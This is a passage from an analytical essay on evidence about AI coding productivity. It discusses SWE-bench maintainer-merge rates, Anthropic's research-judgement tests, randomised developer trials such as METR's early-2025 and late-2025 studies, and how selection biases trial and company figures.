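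The published numbers also lag behind the models in use. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and publishes the result only once the model is public. It also skips some releases, and its list of recent models without a time horizon once included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a forecaster trying to judge the current pace of research inside a laboratory is usually looking at a score for a model that its researchers have already replaced.

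None of these corrections has a fixed size, and their net direction depends on how the agent is used. The score is probably too high for an agent that works unsupervised in a large old codebase, but it may well be too low for one that works beside an expert who checks it every half hour.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

METR (2026) measured one of the corrections directly for SWE-bench. It asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review AI-written patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

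Maintainers often disagree about which patches to merge, so METR measured how often they reject good ones. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 50%.

On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues. The maintainers would have merged about 21%, or a little over 30% after correcting for their own inconsistency. The corrected rate is roughly 24 points below the test score, which means they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had bad style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. The proportions varied by model, and the move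 from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality.

This doesn't prove that agents can't write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the style problems. But the study also made some things easier for the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and the fixes were small, with the average human patch in the sample changing only about 17 lines.

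METR also checked for the opposite error, where the tests reject a patch that a maintainer would accept, and found it in only one of 27 issues. Test scores on this benchmark were therefore too high much more often than too low, at least by the standard of a first review.

Whether the gap is growing is less certain. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, it shrank to about four points, well within the noise. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but roughly as good by May 2026. If they are right, halving a 2026 score because of this study would be too large a correction.

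### The tests nearest to research

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

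A 52x speed-up removes 98% of the running time, which is possible only if the starting code wasted nearly all of it. A large training run that engineers have tuned for months doesn't waste that much, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real training speed-up. Comparing models with each other or with a person is more useful, because they all start from the same code. But the human figure doesn't show what speed-up a researcher would reach in a month. The test also leaves out the work of deciding that the code is worth speeding up, writing the checks, and finding out whether the faster code still works at full scale.

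The 52x describes how much faster the code runs, which is different from how much faster the researcher works. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to measuring the latter. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up. The pilot covered a single task, and nobody worked without AI, so the 1.8x is a gain over an older model. Still, it suggests that a large jump in what a model achieves alone can lead to only a modest saving in human time.

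Anthropic's other test concerns judgement. Its researchers searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which colleagues were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the human researcher took a detour. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had each propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

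Those moments favour the AI, because Anthropic chose them for the human's mistakes. In the same test on 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the model's step only about 20% of the time. This second set was a check on the judge, and the result is reassuring, since a judge that simply favoured AI would have favoured it there too. It also shows that 64% can't be taken as the model's win rate over a whole session. If every moment in a session were of one type or the other, more than two-thirds would have to be detours for the model to win half of all comparisons. If a quarter were detours, it would win about 31%.

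The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, though, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The test also starts after a researcher has made the most important choice, which problem to investigate, and has worked on it for some time. The model only has to suggest the next step, and it can use all of that work. The test ends there, so nobody knows whether the suggestion would have led anywhere.

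METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored for usefulness. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, so the first result is stronger evidence about automating research than most benchmark failures. But a test on which every model scores zero, like a saturated test, can't show which model is better. It also can't show how close any model is to a first success.

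## Read the randomised trials of developers

Benchmarks measure agents working alone, so they don't show whether people work faster with AI. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised trial. Published results range from a 56% cut in working time to a 19% increase. Much of that spread arises because researchers measured different things and timed different groups of developers.

### What chance assignment secures

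Suppose an engineer has five one-hour tasks, five four-hour tasks and an AI tool that makes no difference to any of them. If the engineer uses the tool only on the easy tasks, tasks done with AI will average one hour and those done without it four, an apparent 4x speed-up. If a coin flip decides which tasks get AI, easy and hard tasks will be split roughly evenly between the two groups. So will everything else that affects the time, including unrecorded factors such as tiredness. Any remaining difference comes from AI or luck, and a confidence interval shows how much luck could have contributed.

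Random assignment doesn't make the participants typical of other developers, so a result for 16 open-source developers may not hold for engineers at an AI laboratory. It also doesn't ensure that people follow their assignment. Some people with access to the tool ignore it, and some without access use a chatbot anyway. If only half the people in the AI group use the tool, and it makes them 20% more productive, the group's average rises by 10%. Researchers may report the 10%, which is the effect of offering the tool, or scale it up to the 20% effect on people who use it, so anyone comparing two trials has to check which figure each one gives.

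### Task, person or team

Researchers can randomise access to AI by task, by person or by team. In METR's first trial of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised it by task. Each developer worked on some tasks with AI and on others without, so differences between fast and slow developers largely cancelled out.

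This design requires developers to describe their tasks in advance, so the trial misses work that people take on only because AI has made it easier. It also requires them to do about half their tasks without AI, which fewer developers now accept. Timing a task is hard when the developer does something else while an agent works on it.

Randomising people avoids some of these problems, because each person's whole job can change. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed such trials at three companies. But developers' output varies widely, so these trials need many participants. If the number of pull requests that developers merge in a month had a standard deviation as large as its average, a trial would need about 1,570 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain.

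The real trials show the same problem. Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers and estimated a gain of 26% with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%. METR's interval is slightly narrower, with only 16 developers and 246 tasks. The two trials measured different things, but the comparison shows how much precision researchers gain by having each developer work both with and without AI.

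Randomising whole teams would capture effects that the other designs miss, such as a reviewer overloaded with colleagues' AI-written pull requests. But people on one team share a codebase, a manager and deadlines, so eight of them provide much less information than eight unrelated people. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in output that lies between teams. With 60 teams of eight and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4, so the 480 developers provide only as much information as 200 unrelated ones.

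When trials that randomise tasks became harder to run, METR (2026) considered randomising developers instead. It concluded that developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but that recruiting would be harder because some participants would have to give up AI altogether. The trial would also be less likely to detect an effect. Another option was to give everyone the same fixed task. This would solve both selection problems only if people still agreed to take part, and the task would not come from the developers' own work.

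Trials also differ in the outcome they measure. METR measured how long developers took to finish tasks they had defined before randomisation. Company trials usually count output, such as pull requests. AI can raise that count without more work getting done, for example if developers start splitting one change into two pull requests. But a count also includes useful extra work, which timing a fixed task misses.

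### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran its trial between February and June 2025. It recruited developers from its professional networks and from active contributors to large open-source projects. Most had more than a decade of experience. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects had strict standards for contributions, and on average they were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

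Each developer listed real work that the project needed, mostly bug fixes and new features, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. When it was forbidden, they could still use ordinary search engines.

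METR paid the developers $150 an hour and gave them training and a subscription to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent. Before the study, 44% of them had used Cursor. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Developers reported their own working time, including the time they spent on changes after a reviewer's comments. METR checked these reports against screen recordings. On the tasks that had both, the slowdown was 24% by self-reported time and 25% by the recordings, so misreported hours can't explain the result.

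Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is equivalent to a speed-up factor of 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x).

The raw averages differed by more, 34%. By chance, the tasks on the AI side were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, so METR corrected for this with the equation

ln(T) = α + β·A + δ·ln(F)

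Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and A is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not. The term with F adjusts for differences in task difficulty. β is the effect of AI after that adjustment, and a value of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time, because e^0.17 is about 1.19. Developers made their forecasts before they knew the result of the coin flip, so whether AI was allowed could not have affected the forecasts.

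Four other ways of estimating the 19% slowdown gave similar results. But the original interval came within two percentage points of zero, and a method that also allowed for luck in which developers METR had recruited gave a somewhat wider one. The trial is good evidence against a large speed-up for these developers, but not strong evidence that the true slowdown was close to 19%.

### What METR tested as explanations

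METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, which overlap a good deal. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it even when it slowed them down. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on types of task they had done many times before. The codebases were big and complicated. Much of what a developer needed to know, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of old data, was not written down anywhere the model could read it.

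The fifth was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they did accept. In the recordings that METR labelled, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also had to write prompts and were idle slightly more often.

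The evidence on ten other possible causes of the slowdown was unclear. One was that developers did more on each task when they had AI, in which case the extra time would have produced extra work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, but a difference that size could easily be chance, and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest.

Inexperience with Cursor was another possible explanation for the slowdown, but the evidence for it weakened after publication. The one developer initially counted as having more than 50 hours of Cursor use had shown an apparent 25% gain with AI. A second developer then told METR that they'd had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. That developer had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks cut the group's gain to roughly zero.

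METR found evidence against the remaining six. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slowed down by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor didn't cause the slowdown. Developers rarely used AI on tasks where it was barred, and METR found three cases in 54 recordings of such tasks. Developers who had completed all their assigned tasks were slowed down by 21%, so unfinished tasks didn't cause the slowdown either. All of these comparisons split an already small sample, and METR warns against relying on any one of them.

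### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, which is a speed-up of 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84x. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers'. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result, and the economists expected a cut of 39% and the specialists 38%.

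The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, and many hours of using it barely changed their minds.

METR considers this gap a more robust finding than the slowdown. Even the most favourable end of the interval, 2% more time, is far from the 20% less that developers estimated. For that reason, METR considered making the overestimate its headline, but decided that this would play down a slowdown that it had measured and that was in some tension with its own results on how long a task AI agents could complete.

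One possible reason for the gap is that work with AI feels easier. Some developers described it as less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A person can reasonably prefer a slower method that is less tiring, but if that ease raises developers' estimates of their speed-up, a forecaster who relies on those estimates will be misled.

Other studies show signs of the same pattern. *Dear Diary* (Butler and Haniyur, 2024), a trial at Microsoft, found that regular use made developers rate AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable, while their trust in the code stayed the same. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists that trial among those with no significant change in merged pull requests. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, which counted 187 different measures of productivity across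 the literature, reports that findings based on opinion are largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results include many more neutral and negative ones.

This is a reason to distrust estimates by staff at AI companies, but dividing them all by 1.5 would be wrong, because that factor comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they knew well.

### The company trials

The earlier trials found gains from tools that mostly suggested code as the developer typed. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished in 55.8% less time, a speed-up of about 2.3x. The task was small and self-contained, and developers could see the tests their code had to pass. Becker and colleagues also point out that the models had probably seen many similar programs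 in training. Several of the researchers on the Copilot trial worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

Paradis and colleagues set a harder task in 2024. According to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, 96 full-time Google engineers did one complex C++ assignment of the kind found in a large company. Those with AI took about 21% less time, a speed-up of about 1.27x. Everyone did the same task, so the researchers could compare times directly, but the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a week of varied work.

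The trials that Cui and colleagues analysed come closest to ordinary work at scale. MIT Sloan reports that Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer designed and ran the trials themselves, giving some developers Copilot before others, and that the researchers analysed the data afterwards. *(논문 요약) The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, a Korean summary of the paper, dates Microsoft's trial to September 2022 and Accenture's, with 320 developers, to July 2023. The researchers cut the Microsoft sample from 1,746 people to 1,521, mainly by dropping those who weren't software developers.

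In the pooled result, developers who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. If they worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, they spent 21% less time on each pull request. That nearly matches Google's figure, but the match looks like a coincidence because the interval around 26% is wide.

The estimated gains also differed between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis by Cui and colleagues estimated a rise in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Murphy-Hill and colleagues write that some field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests while others found a significant gain. But they cite this earlier analysis for the first result and the pooled paper for the second,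 so part of the split comes from analysing the same trials before and after the researchers had enough data to tell a gain from noise.

### Trials with coding agents

Trials from 2026 have examined more closely what happens after the first task is finished. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Those with the agent finished faster and more accurately, and novices did as well as experts.

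The students then answered questions about their own code, and the agent group did much worse. Next, everyone had to extend the game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did little better than the others despite starting with more accurate code, and did worse than students whose starting code was equally accurate. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found a similar loss of understanding in a randomised trial with 52 developers, except among those who used AI for explanations instead of handing the work over.

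Borg (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to work with. Of its 151 participants, nearly all professionals, some added a feature to a Java application, with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended the results without AI. Whether the original developer had used AI made no significant difference to the second group. The assistants were older than today's agents, but together with the student trial, the result suggests that the main difficulty is for the person who let AI write the code and then has to change it unaided. A trial that times only the first task would miss that difficulty, though it matters less if the same agent will always be available for later tasks.

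The newest trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), studied social scientists rather than developers. Starting in March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 who hadn't yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group over six months. The group with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers.

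Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still become publications. Many people in the control group also used AI, so the trial compared different amounts of AI use. For data analysis, 42% of the people given Claude Code used AI, against 35% of the control group, and such a small difference makes a visible effect on papers unlikely.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt agents, and they produced more research than people who hadn't. Agents may have caused some of the difference, but productive researchers may also be quicker to try new tools. The randomised comparison separates these explanations, and it shows more projects started but, so far, no more papers.

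None of these trials shows how much faster an experienced engineer works with a 2026 agent than with no AI. METR tried to measure this in late 2025 but couldn't get a reliable estimate.

### How a slowdown and a gain can both be right

| Trial | People | Work | Tool | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Recruited developers | One small new program | Copilot suggestions | 56% less time |
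| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One complex C++ task | Google's internal tools | 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their normal jobs | Copilot suggestions | 26% more completed tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source experts | Their own tasks in code they knew well | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | One small new website | Agent, compared with a chatbot | Faster and more accurate at first, weaker understanding |
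| Anthropic | Social scientists, 400 of them given access | Their own research | Claude Code | 14% more projects, no more papers |

Tool quality can't explain the order of these results, because the developers in METR's trial did worse than Copilot's users did in 2022 despite having much better models. Developers' experience and the codebases they worked in are more likely explanations. METR's data support this, as do the larger gains for less experienced people in the company trials.

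For example, suppose two engineers each have to make the same change to a large program. One has maintained it for years, knows which file to open and needs 40 minutes. The other joined last month and needs 120 minutes, most of it spent learning how the program works. With AI, the maintainer spends 50 minutes writing a prompt, waiting, and correcting code that ignores the project's conventions. The newcomer spends 70 minutes, because the AI finds the right file and the newcomer, who knows less about those conventions, corrects less of the code.

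The maintainer is 25% slower with AI, and the newcomer is 1.7x as fast. Together they need 120 minutes instead of 160, so a company that employed one of each would correctly report a gain of 1.33x, while a trial of maintainers alone would correctly report a slowdown. Forecasters therefore need to know which engineer the staff of an AI laboratory resemble. Like the maintainer, they work on large codebases that they know well, but they also write many new scripts for experiments, where METR's results are consistent with large gains.

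The form of the tool may also matter. A developer can ignore a bad suggestion from Copilot in a second or two, but a failed attempt by an agent may waste half an hour. More powerful tools can therefore waste more of a developer's time until their failures become rare enough.

METR's result also dates quickly. It describes experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and METR stressed that better models could speed up the same people on the same projects. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anybody still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. That is fair if they cite it for the speed-up from today's agents, but it goes too far if they cite it for how badly people judge their own speed.

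### Benchmark success beside a slowdown

The slowdown occurred even though the developers were using models that scored well on benchmarks. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) gives SWE-bench Verified scores of 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent's ability to fix more than half of a benchmark's real bugs by itself therefore doesn't guarantee that it will save developers time.

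But a benchmark credits an agent for every task it completes, while a trial measures what AI adds to what the developer could do alone. These developers could do nearly all of the tasks themselves, so AI could help only by saving them time. Their work also had to pass review. In early tests by METR on tasks from some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core functionality right but left out documentation or tests and broke style rules, so somebody would have had to finish the work.

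The tasks were also harder than their two-hour average suggests. METR had recently reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, but those times came from people new to the project, whereas the developers in this trial had spent years on the code. If a newcomer would have needed four times as long, these were eight-hour tasks by METR's measure, and the model would have failed at most of them on its own.

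Some rough arithmetic shows how a high score turns into lost time. Suppose a task takes an expert 60 minutes without AI. Prompting the agent, waiting for it and checking its work take 25 minutes. If the result is good, finishing it off takes another 10 minutes, and if it's bad, the expert throws it away and spends the full 60. With p as the chance of a good result, the expected time in minutes is

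25 + 10p + 60(1 − p) = 85 − 50p

AI breaks even when the success rate p is 50%. If every patch that passed the tests were good enough, a 62% success rate would mean the task took 54 minutes, slightly less than without AI. But when METR later had maintainers review AI patches, they would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed. Halving the success rate to 31% makes the task take about 70 minutes, 16% longer than without AI. The figures are invented, so their closeness to METR's 19% is a coincidence, but a modest drop in p is enough to turn a gain into a loss.

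The same formula gives a speed-up when the agent is more reliable. At 80% reliability the task takes 45 minutes, a speed-up of 1.33x, and at 95% it takes under 38. An expert who learned to trust the agent could also check less, which would shorten the fixed 25 minutes. A fairly small improvement in reliability could therefore reverse the result for the same developers on the same code.

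## Correct for missing developers and missing tasks

AI tools improved quickly after METR's first trial, and in August 2025 METR began a second one to see whether experienced developers now worked faster with AI. The trial failed to measure this reliably, and Becker, Rush and colleagues said so when they published the raw results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

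### METR's second trial

As in the first trial, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The second trial was much larger, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and newer. METR paid everyone $50 an hour, down from $150.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), a speed-up of 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x). The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), a speed-up of 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x). Both intervals include zero effect.

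Some people online reported this as a new finding of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrected that reading in *METR's developer productivity research*. The 18% comes from ten people, and 18% less time would mean 22% more work per hour.

The difference between the two groups is also hard to interpret. The new developers saved less time, although AI might be expected to help more on small, new projects than on old ones that a developer knows well. Judging by the intervals, the difference is about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

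Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it says its data are only very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's progress report described the same result more firmly, as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the data better.

### Which way each problem pushes the result

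An increased share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, as its study requires. If those who decline to take part expect the most from AI and really do gain the most, the average speed-up among the remaining developers is too low.

Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, even though, at $50 an hour, doing one by hand would have paid $1,000 and using AI $100. Leaving out such tasks lowers the measured time saving.

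Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the recorded times without AI are too short and the saving again looks too small. Dropping tasks after the assignment is a worse statistical problem than withholding them beforehand, because the tasks left in the two groups are no longer comparable. Withholding tasks keeps the groups comparable and only narrows the set of work the result applies to.

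METR thinks its pay cut contributed to developers refusing to take part and withholding tasks, though less than their rising expectations of AI did. Because METR cut the pay while AI tools were improving, nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed.

**Several agents at once.** Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long the first task had taken. For example, a task that takes an hour by hand might take ten minutes to prompt, 40 minutes of waiting and ten minutes of checking. Recording the whole hour gives no saving, but recording only the 20 minutes of attention gives a 67% saving.

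The design may also miss gains from working in parallel, because it treats each task separately. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that, of seven METR staff, the one with the largest estimated time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This is a correlation among seven people, and some of the extra work may have had little value.

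Some developers said their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in code quality or the number of tests they wrote. These differences can bias the measured speed-up in either direction. Writing extra tests takes time, which makes AI look slower than it is, while careless code makes it look faster.

METR concludes that, on balance, its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, although not every problem biases the estimates downward. METR also notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, and staff at an AI laboratory are likely to resemble them more than they resemble the developers who stayed.

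### How much a few withheld tasks can hide

Suppose 100 tasks each take two hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 1.8 hours each and 30 take half an hour each, so AI saves about 30% of the total time. If developers keep 20 of those 30 tasks out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 18%.

| Tasks included | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 | 141 | 30% |
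| 80, with 20 of the fast ones withheld | 160 | 131 | 18% |
| 70, with all 30 fast ones withheld | 140 | 126 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, so the match between 18% and the result for METR's returning developers is a coincidence. METR's regression uses proportional changes and gives long and short tasks equal weight, so in this example it would give 23%, compared with 39% for the full set, which is a gap of similar size.

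The bias can be much larger if the withheld tasks are long. Suppose the list also includes five tasks of the kind that the developer described, each taking 20 hours by hand and two with AI. These are less than a twentieth of the tasks but a third of the hours without AI. All 105 tasks take 300 hours without AI and 151 with it, so the true saving is 50%. If developers withhold those five as well as the 20, the trial still finds a saving of 18%.

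When all tasks take equally long by hand, the measured saving is

[(1 − h)s + h(1 − w)S] / (1 − hw)

Here h is the share of tasks on which AI helps a lot (0.3 in the example), S is the saving on those tasks (75%), s is the saving on the rest (10%), and w is the fraction of the high-saving tasks that developers withhold (two-thirds). A forecaster who knew w and S could work back from the trial's result to the true saving, but METR's survey gives neither. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, so a developer who withheld one counts the same as a developer who withheld ten.

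### What the remaining data show

METR released its data, so outsiders can at least check how much the time saving varied among the tasks developers did submit. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a saving of 6% across the whole sample. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before random assignment, that it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. In a separate model that let the effect vary by developer, the largest individual saving was 25%.

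The split fits METR's explanation, since tasks with high expected savings did show larger savings. But TFD didn't estimate the uncertainty, and chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because it gave larger differences. The seven-point gap could easily be noise.

A saving of 12% is also small for tasks on which developers expected to save an hour or more. Developers used the same kind of forecast to choose which tasks to withhold, so the missing tasks may have had smaller real savings than they believed. This argument is weaker for the extreme cases. If one of the 20-hour issues took six hours with AI instead of the two the developer expected, AI would still save 70% of the time.

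TFD also made a rough adjustment for selection by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their time savings lay near the top of the observed range. In effect, this averages 6% with 13% for the missing tasks, averages 25% with 32% for the developers who gain most, and then averages the two results to get a saving of about 20%, or a speed-up of 1.25x. TFD deliberately chose high numbers and says the method can't truly correct for selection. The estimate could still be too low, because it assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best of the observed ones, and nothing in the sample comes close to the 90% saving on a task that falls from 20 hours to two.

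### Six other designs

METR listed six other ways to measure the gain. Four of them had produced results by the end of November 2026.

| Design | Main weakness | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Costly, and too short to show how a job changes | None found |
| Observational data | People choose when to use AI | February 2026 |
| Questionnaires | People misjudge their own speed | May 2026 |
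| Everyone does the same fixed task | The task isn't the developers' own work | November 2026, as a pilot |
| Evaluations of agents working alone | No direct measure of how much people gain | November 2026 |
| Each developer always or never has AI | More people refuse to join, and the trial is less likely to detect an effect | None found |

METR's lists of research notes (*Notas de investigación*, in Spanish, up to 30 November) and research papers (*研究*, in Chinese, up to July) include no short intensive trial, no trial that randomises developers, and no repeat of the original design. Such trials are also getting harder to pay for. METR (2026) points out in the report on its survey of technical workers that as AI improves, finishing the same tasks without it takes more extra effort.

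For its observational study, METR took 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, so nobody had to give up AI, and had an AI model estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings for the seven people ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these as a soft upper bound because the records contain only work for which people chose to use AI. The second trial was biased the other way, because it lost the tasks that AI speeds up most. The true speed-up probably lies between the two sets of results, but the people and tools differ, and the range is too wide to be much use to a forecaster.

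Nonresponse was also a problem for the questionnaire. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were 1.4x to 2x, but only about 2% of the people it contacted by email replied.

METR's fixed-task pilot compared two AI models with each other, so it has no figure for work without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes establishing once how long a set of tasks takes without AI, then paying people to do them with each new model. With 50 tasks averaging an hour each, that would cost roughly $10,000 per model. One of its example tasks is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours without AI. If the true figure were 40, the speed-up on that task would be half as large for every model, but comparisons between models would still hold.

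Evaluations avoid the recruitment problem, but Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

### Selection in company figures

Missing cases mostly lowered the result of METR's trial, but they usually raise company figures, because companies choose which teams, tools and measures to include, and AI tends to have done less in the cases they leave out. Anthropic's average AI code share was about 50% when its chief executive was citing the many teams that had reached 90%.

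Rules about which tools staff may use also affect a code share. Domenic, a developer on Google's Chrome team who took part in METR's first trial, wrote that Google employees could use only the company's own Gemini-based tools at work. Such a rule can raise the share of code from those tools whether or not they save time, so a rising share is weaker evidence of their usefulness than it would be if engineers could choose. The rule can also lower the share where the permitted tools work poorly. Google's internal tools targeted its private main codebase first, but Domenic worked on Chromium, the open-source code behind the Chrome browser. When Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent, in June 2025, he tried it for a week and kept running into basic problems such as running out of memory.

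A subtler bias arises when people choose work because AI does it well. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) uses an example to show how far this can distort a figure. An engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer's daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each.

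The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67x. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3x. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen 2.24x. A company that counted only pull requests could report 5x. All four figures are correct for the same engineer, but METR expects the gain in value to lie between 1.67x and 3x if people know how much AI helps on each task and choose their work accordingly.

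METR calls work that people do only because it takes little effort with AI "Cadillac tasks". According to METR's transcript study, an internal Anthropic survey found that 27% of work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened. This matters for interpreting Anthropic's report that its contributors merge 8x as much code per day as before AI. From that figure, Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, infers a gain of more than 2x for individual researchers, though others at METR disagree.

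Firms that measure honestly still give a misleading picture if they publish only their good results. If AI raises output by 10% at each of 100 firms, and each firm measures the gain with a typical error of ten percentage points, about 16 firms will measure a gain above 20%. If only those firms announce their results, the announced gains will average about 25%.

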